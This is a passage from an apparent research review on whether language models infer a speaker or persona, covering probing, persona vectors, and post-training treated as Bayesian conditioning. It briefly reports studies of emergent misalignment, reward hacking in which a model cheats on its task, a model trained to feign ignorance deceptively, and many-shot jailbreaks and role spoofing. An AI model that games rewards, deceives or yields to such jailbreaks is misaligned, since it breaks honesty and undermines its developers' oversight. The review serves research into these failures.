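A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a paper on speech models, warns that a probe can rely on a correlate that the model does not use. The information may also be obvious from the words alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes for a text's authorship with classifiers that see only short strings of characters or words, or 14 surface statistics such as sentence length. Another baseline is a probe on the input embeddings,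 the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. If a probe on later layers does no better than these baselines, it gives no evidence that the network has inferred anything about the author.

The flight experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues shows how information can be present in a network but unused. To represent a preference, such as one for low prices, they averaged the activations from conversations in which the ideal assistant was most confident of it. They then blended this average into the activations at 33 token positions and eight consecutive layers. They counted a result as good if the recommendation changed when the new belief required it and otherwise stayed the same.

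The copy trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations scored 77% when layers 18 to 25 were altered, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. When the upper layers were altered instead, the score fell to chance, although a probe could still read the belief there. The copy trained on users' true choices scored 52%, close to chance, although a probe could read its beliefs too.

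### Predicting whether an answer will be truthful

Joshi and colleagues looked for a truthful persona in Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA, a set by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that invites common misconceptions. They recorded Alpaca's activations at every layer as it processed each question, then let it answer. A second model labelled each answer as truthful or untruthful. They trained a probe to predict this label from the activations recorded before Alpaca began its answer. They used half of the questions for training and the other half for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

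They measured success with a weighted F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights the two labels by how common they are. Random guessing would score about 50%. Applied to the last token of the prompt, the probe beat random guessing starting in very early layers and peaked at about 65% at layer 17. At that layer, its score was no better than chance on the instruction, which was the same for every question, and rose as the probe was applied to later tokens in the question.

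To check whether the probe had only learned which topics Alpaca handles badly, Joshi and colleagues scored it separately on the six largest topics. The probe beat chance on five. Probing the last token of the finished answer gave only a slightly better score, so most of the information the probe could use was already present at the end of the question.

The activations at the question can't contain the answer, so Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detects the question's style or a false assumption in it. The model may be using these cues to infer an unreliable speaker, but the probe may just be picking up a type of question that Alpaca tends to get wrong. A better test would keep the question fixed and change only the text before it, for example from a careful professor's remarks to a conspiracy theorist's. If the probe's prediction changed, and altering the same activations changed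 the answer, the evidence that the model infers a speaker would be much stronger. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which Li and colleagues made a model more truthful by altering the activations of particular attention heads. These experiments show that activations can control truthfulness, but the same result would be expected if the model had a general feature for truth and didn't represent a speaker.

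### A persona as an average activation

Yan and colleagues extended their work on task vectors from small networks to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. The three personas they used were a psychopath, someone interested in science and an agreeable person. Each prompt listed up to 128 first-person statements that one persona would endorse and ended with the line "Another statement about myself:". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of that line, which was the same in every prompt.

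As in the small networks, a vector of average activations represented each source. Here the sources were personas, and each vector came from three prompts of 128 statements by the same persona. For each new prompt, the average activation for prompts of that length was subtracted, and the remainder was fitted as a combination of the three persona vectors, with weights that add up to 1.

For prompts with the psychopath's statements, the weights at layer 6 were:

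| Statements | Psychopath | Interested in science | Agreeable | Variation explained by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 72% |

Averaged over the three personas, the weight on the right one reached 0.96. A similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also gave 0.96.

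The method itself determines both ends of the curve, although these weights look like posterior probabilities. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so every weight must be one third. At 128 statements, a weight near 1 shows that new statements from a persona put the network in nearly the same state as the statements used to build that persona's vector. When Yan and colleagues rebuilt a vector from two of its three prompts and fitted the third, the weight was 0.94. The weights can also be negative or exceed 1, so they aren't strictly probabilities.

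The persona result can't be checked against a true posterior, because nobody knows how common each persona is in the web text the model was trained on, or how likely each persona is to write each statement. In the dice experiments, the researchers chose both. Yan and colleagues therefore describe the persona result as qualitative evidence.

In a version with five personas and yes-or-no questions, the weight on the right persona correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the model answering in character. But both rise as the prompt gets longer, so a high correlation is easy to get.

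The shape of the curve is more informative, because it suggests that evidence accumulates more slowly than it would for a reader choosing between three fixed speakers. After one statement, the psychopath's weight is 0.40 and the other two average 0.30, a ratio of 4 to 3. If the weights were posterior probabilities and each later statement multiplied the odds by this ratio, the psychopath's weight would reach 0.61 after four statements and 0.98 after sixteen. The measured weights are 0.50 and 0.60. Evidence also accumulated more slowly in the behavioural experiments.

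Yan and colleagues also tested prompts of 32 statements, some by the psychopath and the rest by the science enthusiast. The psychopath's weight rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements. A reader who assumed that one of the two had written the whole prompt would switch from one persona to the other much more sharply. If each statement favoured its own persona by 4 to 3, twenty psychopathic statements and twelve scientific ones would give odds of 10 to 1 on the psychopath, and twenty-four and eight would give odds of 100 to 1.

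A running summary of what the speaker has said would explain the straight line better than a choice between fixed characters would. Such a summary could still be Bayesian, because someone estimating a new speaker's traits would also expect a mixture of both kinds of statement. Yan and colleagues note that a single attention layer could compute such a summary, which may explain why the personas were already visible at layer 1 in Qwen.

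The researchers have not yet altered the persona weights in a large model to see whether its writing changes. In their small networks, altering such weights did change the predictions, and the new predictions followed the average over all the sources, including when several had similar weights. A predictor that used only the most probable source matched that average well only when that source had nearly all the weight.

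### The whole posterior or only the best guess

To average over sources, a network must represent the probability of each source, not only which one is most likely. Shai and colleagues tested whether small transformers represent this whole posterior. In their example, a process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. The chance is still 50% after the observer sees "01", when the next digit must be the random one, and after "10", when it must be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

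These three observers make the same forecast for the next digit, but their beliefs differ in ways that matter for the digit after it. If the next digit is 0, the observer who saw "01" knows that another 0 follows, while the one who saw "10" knows that a 1 follows. A network that kept only its forecast for the next digit would lose this information.

With three hidden states, a posterior is a point in a triangle. Each corner means certainty about one state, and the centre means that all three are equally likely. Bayes' rule moves the point after each token. If the row vector $\eta$ contains the current probabilities and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the chances of emitting token $x$ and moving from each state to each other state, the new posterior is

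$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. For one three-state process, the possible posteriors form an intricate fractal in the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from this process and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional activations to the correct posteriors. The fractal appeared, even when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the posteriors to different activations, the regression mapped every point to the centre.

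A second process had 36 distinct posteriors, many with the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations correlated strongly with distances between the posteriors ($R^2 = 0.95$), but only weakly with distances between the forecasts ($R^2 = 0.31$). The whole posterior appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers, so a probe on one layer could miss a posterior that the network does represent.

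The experiments did not show how the networks compute the updates, and the processes had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues suggest treating each user in the training data as a separate source. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory for data that mixes sources, and shows how to calculate an ideal predictor's average loss at each position in a sequence. Small transformers approached these values during training, which confirms that their outputs are close to ideal but does not show how they represent the sources.

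In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a much larger base model. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, with only a few active at once. Levinson grouped related features and found 13 groups whose combined activity resembled such a shape. If a group represents a posterior, the position of its activity within the shape should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature does. Five groups passed this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

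Only one group also gave a positive result when Levinson altered it. Its corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person, though the second-person corner was hard to identify. Steering the text toward a chosen corner worked 42% of the time, compared with up to 36% for the random groups. The group had no advantage over single features away from the corners, where a posterior would represent uncertainty. The two groups that seemed to represent register, such as conversational or formal text, failed the prediction test. Levinson calls the results preliminary, and they give little support to the idea that the network represents a posterior over speakers.

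### Whole speakers or separate traits

A posterior over many speakers takes a lot of numbers to store. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a full posterior needs 1,048,575 numbers. Storing a separate probability for each trait requires only 20 numbers.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers represent several hidden processes jointly or separately. Each token in their data combined the outputs of five processes, but nothing in the tokens revealed this. Every process had a three-dimensional state, so a joint representation needed $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions and separate ones needed $5 \times 2 = 10$. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the model represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular directions.

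Separate representations lose no information if the processes are independent given the tokens so far. To break this condition, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. A random token carries no information about any of the processes, and a reader can't tell which tokens are random, so uncertainty about one process becomes linked to uncertainty about the others. The networks still learned separate representations first. With 20% random tokens, they largely kept these representations, and with more noise they gradually added dimensions to recover the lost information.

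Human traits are also linked, which is why formal prose can be evidence of accuracy under the persona theory. If large models also tend to form separate representations, they may store traits individually and lose some of the links between them. The emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are consistent with this, because the model uses the same ones for whichever character is speaking.

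A researcher could distinguish the two possibilities by comparing prompts that imply the same probability for each trait but different combinations of traits. Suppose one prompt makes the speaker equally likely to be polite and truthful or foul-mouthed and dishonest, while another makes all four combinations of manners and honesty equally likely. Under both prompts, the speaker has a 50% chance of being polite and a 50% chance of being truthful. If the speaker then swears, the first prompt implies a liar, while the second still leaves a 50% chance of honesty. A network that had stored only the two separate probabilities would respond to the swearing in the same way after either prompt.

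The right response wouldn't prove that the network had stored the combinations, because a transformer can look back at the prompt. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which earlier tokens their Bayesian-trained model could use. Its agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84% to 68% when it could only gather the evidence all at once, and to 56% when it could only update round by round. The model therefore seems to rely more on rereading the conversation than on updating a stored belief. To show that the network stores a posterior over whole speakers, researchers would have to find the combinations in the activations and change them.

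Researchers would need to measure the effects of such an intervention beyond the next word, because uncertainty between a pirate and a lawyer can look like a single speaker who is a bit of both. Similarly, a 50–50 choice between two dice gives the same probabilities for the next roll as a single die with their average probabilities. Suppose the pirate uses a nautical word in 40% of sentences and never a legal one, and the lawyer does the reverse. Whether the model is evenly split between the two speakers or predicts a single blended one, the next sentence has a 20% chance of containing a nautical word and a 20% chance of containing a legal one.

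The difference appears over two sentences. If the speaker is either the pirate or the lawyer, a nautical word in one sentence is never paired with a legal word in the other. If the speaker is a blend whose sentences are independent, this happens 8% of the time. A researcher could test for the difference by setting the activations halfway between the two characters once, at the end of the prompt, and letting the model write many continuations. If the model represents a posterior over whole speakers, about half of the texts should sound like the pirate and half like the lawyer. If it represents separate traits, most long texts should contain some of both.

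## What post-training does to a mixture of speakers

A base model's prior over speakers comes from its training corpus. Post-training could change that prior, change how each speaker behaves, or both. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persona selection, the choice of who speaks in a given context, from persona realization, the production of text in that character. Describing post-training as inference about a speaker implies that it mainly changes persona selection.

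### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The simplest form of this claim treats every training example as evidence about one character, the Assistant. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, which includes several hypotheses about the Assistant. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. A training example pairs an input $x$ with a response $y$. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would write $y$ gain probability, and the others lose it. For $N$ examples,

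$$p(s \mid \text{data}) \propto p(s) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

Prompting and fine-tuning change the probabilities of the speakers by the same rule, but fine-tuning stores the result in the network's weights, so the change carries over to later conversations.

How strongly a response indicates who wrote it depends on the prompt. Suppose a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a well-meaning one to leave a security hole that nobody asked for. One example then turns prior odds of 1 to 1,000 on malice into 1 to 20, and a second independent example makes them 2.5 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, and why it doesn't when the training prompts request such code. *Emergent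 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls this the inference account. In this account, the model revises its representation of the author, and its behavior changes everywhere because it uses that representation everywhere.

The persona selection model is a weaker claim than the formula. Marks and colleagues allow that post-training can teach new skills. For example, no persona in the corpus knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the language model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. They don't claim that the Assistant is a single consistent character, and they leave open whether understanding the Assistant is enough to predict everything a chat model does. They consider the strict view that fine-tuning is simply conditioning somewhat too strong, partly because chat models have some internal features that their base models lack.

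The persona selection model also leaves open some questions about the result of training. It doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different personas apart, which would be a failure of realization.

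### Gradient steps and Bayesian updates

Fine-tuning adjusts a network to make its training examples more probable, and nothing in the procedure applies Bayes' rule explicitly. To compare the two, suppose that training can change only the speakers' probabilities $w_s$. Write them as $w_s = e^{\eta_s} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, where the numbers $\eta_s$ can take any value. The gradient for one example is then

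$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \eta_s} \log \sum_j w_j\, p(y \mid x, j) = p(s \mid x, y) - w_s$$

Each training example moves a speaker's weight in the mixture according to the speaker's posterior probability minus its prior probability, so speakers that the example makes more probable gain weight. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive the same relationship for a mixture of an old source and a new one.

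Training on an example can change the speakers' probabilities by a different amount than Bayes' rule would. Suppose speakers A and B are equally probable, and A gives good answers 90% of the time and B 30%. After one good answer, Bayes' rule raises A's probability from 50% to 75%. The gradient is 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, but how far training moves the probabilities depends on the learning rate and how often the example is repeated.

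Conditioning and fine-tuning can also end with different probabilities for each speaker. If 80% of the answers in a large training set are good, a Bayesian who assumes that one speaker wrote all of them becomes almost certain that it was A, who explains the data better than B does. The training loss treats each example as a new draw from the mixture, so it is lowest when A has a probability of five sixths, which makes exactly 80% of the mixture's answers good. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore leave the Assistant as a mixture that reproduces the variety in the data, whereas conditioning narrows it down to one character.

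Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that if all the training data come from the new source, the optimal probability of the old source is zero, even if the model already describes the old source perfectly. Bayes' rule would give the old source zero probability only if it could not have produced the data. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data comes from the old source, its optimal probability is $\lambda$.

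### Reward training with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a reward $r(y)$ scores each response the model generates. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse a common version that also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. For a fixed prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

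where $\pi_0$ is the distribution of responses before training, $\pi$ is the distribution after it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward. With the penalty, collecting the terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

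The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the maximum is where the divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood.

The evidence here is about a response, not directly about a speaker. If the reward has an upper limit, sampling responses from the original model and accepting each with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ would give the same distribution as the optimum. The optimum is therefore the original model conditioned on its response being accepted.

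To see what this does to speakers, let $\pi_0$ be a mixture in which speaker $s$ has probability $w_s$ and gives response $y$ with probability $\pi_s(y)$. Let $Z_s$ be the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over that speaker's responses. Substituting the mixture into the optimum and regrouping gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \sum_s \left[\frac{w_s Z_s}{Z}\right] \left[\frac{\pi_s(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_s}\right]$$

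Reward training changes both selection and realization. The first bracket is the speaker's new probability, the old one multiplied by the speaker's average exponentiated reward and rescaled. The second bracket is the speaker's new behaviour, shifted toward higher-reward responses.

The second bracket equals the old behaviour only if every response the speaker might give earns the same reward. If this holds for two speakers who share even one possible response, both earn the same reward, so their relative probabilities can't change. Reward training is therefore purely a choice between speakers only if those speakers never write the same thing and the reward depends only on who is writing. Real speakers' possible responses overlap too much for these conditions to hold exactly.

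### A worked example with two speakers

Speakers A and B from the earlier example give good answers 90% and 30% of the time. If $e^{r/\beta}$ is 10 for a good answer and 1 for a bad one, its average is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 = 9.1$ for A and $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 = 3.7$ for B, so A's new probability is 9.1/12.8.

| | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.71 |
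| Probability of B | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Good answers when A speaks | 90% | 99% |
| Good answers when B speaks | 30% | 81% |
| Good answers overall | 60% | 94% |

Changing only the speakers' probabilities would have raised the overall rate to 73%. Even putting all the probability on A would have raised it to only 90%, so the trained model does better than either original speaker.

Post-training also makes the speakers harder to tell apart. A good answer was 3 times as likely from A as from B before post-training, and is only 1.2 times as likely afterwards. A bad answer is now stronger evidence for B, because it is 17 times as likely from B as from A, up from 7, but bad answers have become rare. When A is speaking, the average evidence per answer falls from 1.15 bits to 0.24, so identifying A takes about five times as many answers.

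As the penalty weakens and $\beta$ approaches zero, both speakers come to give only good answers and A's probability approaches 0.75, so the model doesn't settle on A. Training favors A more strongly when the reward covers a longer text by one speaker. If the rewards for five answers in a conversation are added together, the odds on A become about 90 to 1, though B's answers would still be good 81% of the time.

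These formulas apply to each prompt separately, as shown by the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which holds the prompt fixed. They don't predict how rewards for code will affect medical advice. But if training changes the model's estimate of a speaker who appears in both settings, the change should carry over. The conditioning hypothesis is therefore largely a claim about generalisation.

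### When speakers share one prior across prompts

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a mixture whose speakers have fixed behaviour and the same probabilities for every prompt. Let $r_s$ be speaker $s$'s average reward and $\bar{r}$ the average over the mixture. Gradient training without a KL penalty changes the probabilities according to

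$$\frac{d\eta_s}{dt} = w_s\,(r_s - \bar{r})$$

In the long run, all the probability goes to the speakers with the highest average reward. If two speakers tie for the highest, the one that was more probable at the start becomes even more probable relative to the other. A Bayesian update would leave their ratio unchanged.

Barzdukas and colleagues then built a model that behaves this way. They fine-tuned a small chat model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice correctly answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. The same questions appear under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

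The researchers next trained the model on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Bob had little chance to improve because he almost always refused A questions, and reward training can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces. The experiment shows that reward training can select a speaker whose other habits then appear on questions outside that training, though the researchers had made the two characters unusually easy to separate.

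### Role markers

The role markers in a chat transcript name the speaker of each turn, so only the Assistant's traits remain uncertain. Let $\tau$ stand for those traits. If we ignore what the user's words imply about the Assistant,

$$p(\tau \mid \text{transcript}) \propto p(\tau \mid \text{Assistant}) \prod_{i \,\in\, \text{Assistant turns}} p(u_i \mid \tau, \text{earlier turns})$$

Post-training concentrates the prior $p(\tau \mid \text{Assistant})$, which makes the Assistant's character harder to change within a conversation. In the earlier example, the malicious adviser became more probable than the expert after five wrong sentences, but at prior odds of one to a million, it would take thirteen. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain jailbreaks that fill a prompt with compliant answers. They treat those answers as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with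 every request.

Models use more than the markers to identify a role. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes cues in a transcript's structure from cues in its content, such as a short instruction that looks like a user's message. Models generally misidentify the role of text that imitates both kinds of cue.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested role markers directly by putting the same text in the Assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system message, which usually contains a developer's instructions. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal representation of the Assistant's version was distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also recognise the text as their own when asked who wrote it, and none of the other 12 could. By this measure, many models don't treat the Assistant's turn as special,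 although human readers can use the role marker to see who is speaking.

Markers also violate the theorem's condition that delimiters should be nearly neutral between concepts. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and repeated it word for word under another role. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly corrected arithmetic errors that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it corrected 60% of them when a user message repeated the claim and 87% when a system memory block did. Repetition may have drawn attention to the error, since the baseline had no second copy. But in a further test on Qwen2.5-72B, the role label had an effect beyond that of setting the claim apart.

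Defenders of speaker inference can reasonably argue that a name should affect predictions, because a person who has just made a claim is less likely to reject it than a listener is. But if names affect predictions, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. To measure inference about the Assistant's traits, a researcher then has to keep the role markers fixed and vary only what the Assistant says.

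### Training on the Assistant's turns alone

Pretraining counts every token in the loss, but fine-tuning on dialogues often counts only the Assistant's. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) describes a typical version:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the Assistant writes and 0 for user messages and the results of software tools. An example therefore contributes $p(y \mid x, s)$ to the evidence about the Assistant, but not $p(x \mid s)$. If the training data contain many requests for help with fraud, each followed by a refusal, the loss trains the model to predict the refusals but does not directly train it to assign a higher probability to such requests.

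*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that chat models' preference for harmless tasks also affects how they continue a user's message. This contradicts a prediction derived in the paper, that if post-training only changes who speaks in the Assistant's turns, the Assistant's traits should appear only there.

One reply is that the same network predicts every turn, so training it on one character can change the others. Marks and colleagues call this persona leakage. It is plausible, but the theory then needs a further assumption about how far that character's traits spread. Shared weights also don't make a chat model good at every role. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), chat models imitate users poorly when instructed to, and models trained on real users' messages do better.

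The effect of fine-tuning on a text also seems to depend on who is speaking in it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on certain human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on instruction–response pairs based on the same content did. We would expect this if a text is evidence about the Assistant mainly when the Assistant is its speaker.

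### An Assistant that the corpus describes

Early corpora contained helpful experts and fictional robots, but no transcripts of modern chat models. A model trained on such a corpus would have to use the nearest speaker in it or combine traits from several. Marks and colleagues give examples that fit this idea. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". When the researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, which is familiar from stories about AI takeover and which post-training is unlikely to have encouraged.

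Newer corpora contain chat transcripts and discussions of chat models. A base model can therefore recognise the Assistant instead of assembling it from other characters, and fine-tuning should need less evidence to produce it. The reputation of earlier assistants also becomes part of the prior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of badly behaved AI in the pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

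Developers can also use pretraining to supply the character they want. Minder and colleagues inserted an invented character's reflections into a pretraining corpus, then used fine-tuning to connect the character to the Assistant's turns. The fine-tuning responses expressed the character's values and cited the relevant articles of a 35-article constitution. The researchers fine-tuned models pretrained without the character on the same responses, so that they could attribute differences between the models to pretraining.

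Documents can change what a training example implies. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by cheating on its task. Learning to cheat also made their model misaligned in other ways, but not if it had first read documents that separated cheating from bad character. In Bayesian terms, the documents reduced the likelihood ratio of cheating between a malicious Assistant and a benign one.

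These results fit the conditioning hypothesis, with the corpus supplying the prior. They also mean that a test of the hypothesis on one base model may not generalise to another. Base models from 2020 and 2026 start with different priors about the Assistant, so the same fine-tuning examples could move them toward different characters.

### Rewards that match no speaker

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces the original predictor conditioned on some observation. The observation is clear, for example, when the reward $r(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that response $y$ has some property. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r(y)}$, which is the probability that it has the property, and so equals the original distribution conditioned on the property.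 With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is the tenth power of that probability, as if ten independent judges had all confirmed the property.

Even a clear condition may fit several speakers. A reward for helpfulness could favour a helpful AI or one pretending to be helpful. If the two give the same responses in training, they earn the same rewards, and the KL-penalised optimum keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model.

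A reward can also require behaviour that no speaker in the corpus shows. Marks and colleagues imagine training a knowledgeable model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the model as a whole is deceptive, although neither character lies. Inference about a single fixed speaker would not capture the rule that switches between them.

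Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that models rarely learn behaviour in post-training that doesn't come from any persona. Developers mostly reward behaviour that a knowledgeable, ethical person could show, and adapting an existing character is probably easier for a network than learning a new way to pursue goals. Marks and colleagues add that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to learn such behaviour.

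Real training may also stop far from the optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet explain some regularities in reward training, such as a roughly linear relationship between the average reward and the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes mode collapse, in which a model finds one successful kind of response and stops producing others that might be equally good. The KL-penalised optimum would instead keep equally rewarded responses in their original proportions. Collapse is closer to what Barzdukas and colleagues derive for training without a penalty, where one speaker's small initial advantage over equally good speakers keeps growing.

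## Comparisons of base models and chat models

If post-training only changes the probabilities of speakers, a chat model should respond to evidence about an unwanted character just as its base model does, but start from a lower prior. Suppose again that a villain has a prior of 1%, and that he gives his typical answers with probability 0.9, while anyone else gives them with probability 0.3. On the Bayesian learning curve, he reaches even odds after 4.2 such answers. If post-training cuts his prior to 0.01%, this takes 8.4 answers, but the curve has the same slope and still levels off at 0.9. If post-training instead makes the model worse at playing him, so that the probability of his typical answers falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the curve levels off at 0.6.

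A third possibility is that each example counts for half as much, which also moves the crossing point to 8.4 answers. The start of the curve barely distinguishes this from a lower prior, because the first answer is villainous 30.6% of the time with a prior of 1% and 30.0% with a prior of 0.01%. Researchers therefore need the curve's slope and final height as well as the number of examples at which a model's behaviour changes.

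### Fine-tuning on one known source

Arora and colleagues made this comparison on GINC, the artificial corpus with five equally common sources. They took small transformers trained on all five sources and fine-tuned them on text from only one. The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 1% to 100% of the text in five passes through the pretraining corpus. They then tested the transformers on prompts from every source and refitted the Bayesian curve.

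Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the fitted prior much more than the fitted probabilities of each source's own examples. Past a certain amount, the prior moved abruptly to the favoured source, though the amounts tested roughly doubled at each step, so even a steady change might have looked sudden. With more fine-tuning, the networks also became worse at continuing prompts from the other four sources. They were losing knowledge of how those sources behave, which a change of prior alone would not cause.

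The prior moved more slowly in larger networks. Bayes' rule doesn't explain this, because the fine-tuning text is the same evidence for a network of any size. An ideal reader would also need very little text to identify one of five sources. The result therefore supports the idea that light fine-tuning mostly reweights sources, but not that it reweights them by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. The fitted numbers are also less reliable after fine-tuning. The curve's average error rose from 0.028 to 0.070, and the errors of the non-Bayesian curves rose by about as much.

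### Preference training on the same corpus

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. With $y_w$ for the preferred text, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $p_0$ for the model before training, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns log odds into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that training lowers the log probability of the preferred text by 1 nat and that of the rejected text by 5. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, although the model has become less likely to write the text it was supposed to prefer.

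In experiments on GINC, Arora and colleagues applied DPO with samples from one source as the preferred texts and samples from the other four as the rejected ones. DPO lowered the fitted probabilities of every source's own examples, including those of the favoured source. If training had only reweighted the sources, the favoured source's behaviour would have stayed the same.

DPO also changed the shape of the learning curves. The Bayesian curve and the three alternatives to it all fitted them worse as training continued, with average errors of 0.083 to 0.085, so the poor fit is only weak evidence against the Bayesian account in particular. The fall in the favoured source's probabilities is a more direct objection, though it may be a side effect of DPO's loss function rather than of preference training in general.

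### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on questionnaires for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of each persona, but with enough examples the fitted posterior still approached 1. They found the same general pattern for harmful requests. They concluded that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of them, perhaps because tuning uses much less computing power than pretraining.

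The formula guarantees that the fitted posterior will eventually approach 1 whenever the examples are more probable under the persona than under its rival. It doesn't guarantee that this will happen within the length of a real prompt, as it did here, so that part of the result is informative. A lower prior would not explain why the chat version was generally better at learning from examples, or why the base model's performance deteriorated in long prompts, so something other than the prior must have changed too. A single pair of models also can't show how typical the result is.

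No 2026 study appears to compare how fast base and chat models update on the same evidence about a speaker. The belief-dynamics experiments and the persona experiments by Yan and colleagues used only chat models. The closest comparisons concern other kinds of evidence, and their results differ on whether base or chat models respond more. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) tested the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on sorting bank customers' messages into categories after seeing labelled examples. The base model was near chance with few examples and was still improving between 50 and 70 examples per category. The chat version did much better with the same prompts.

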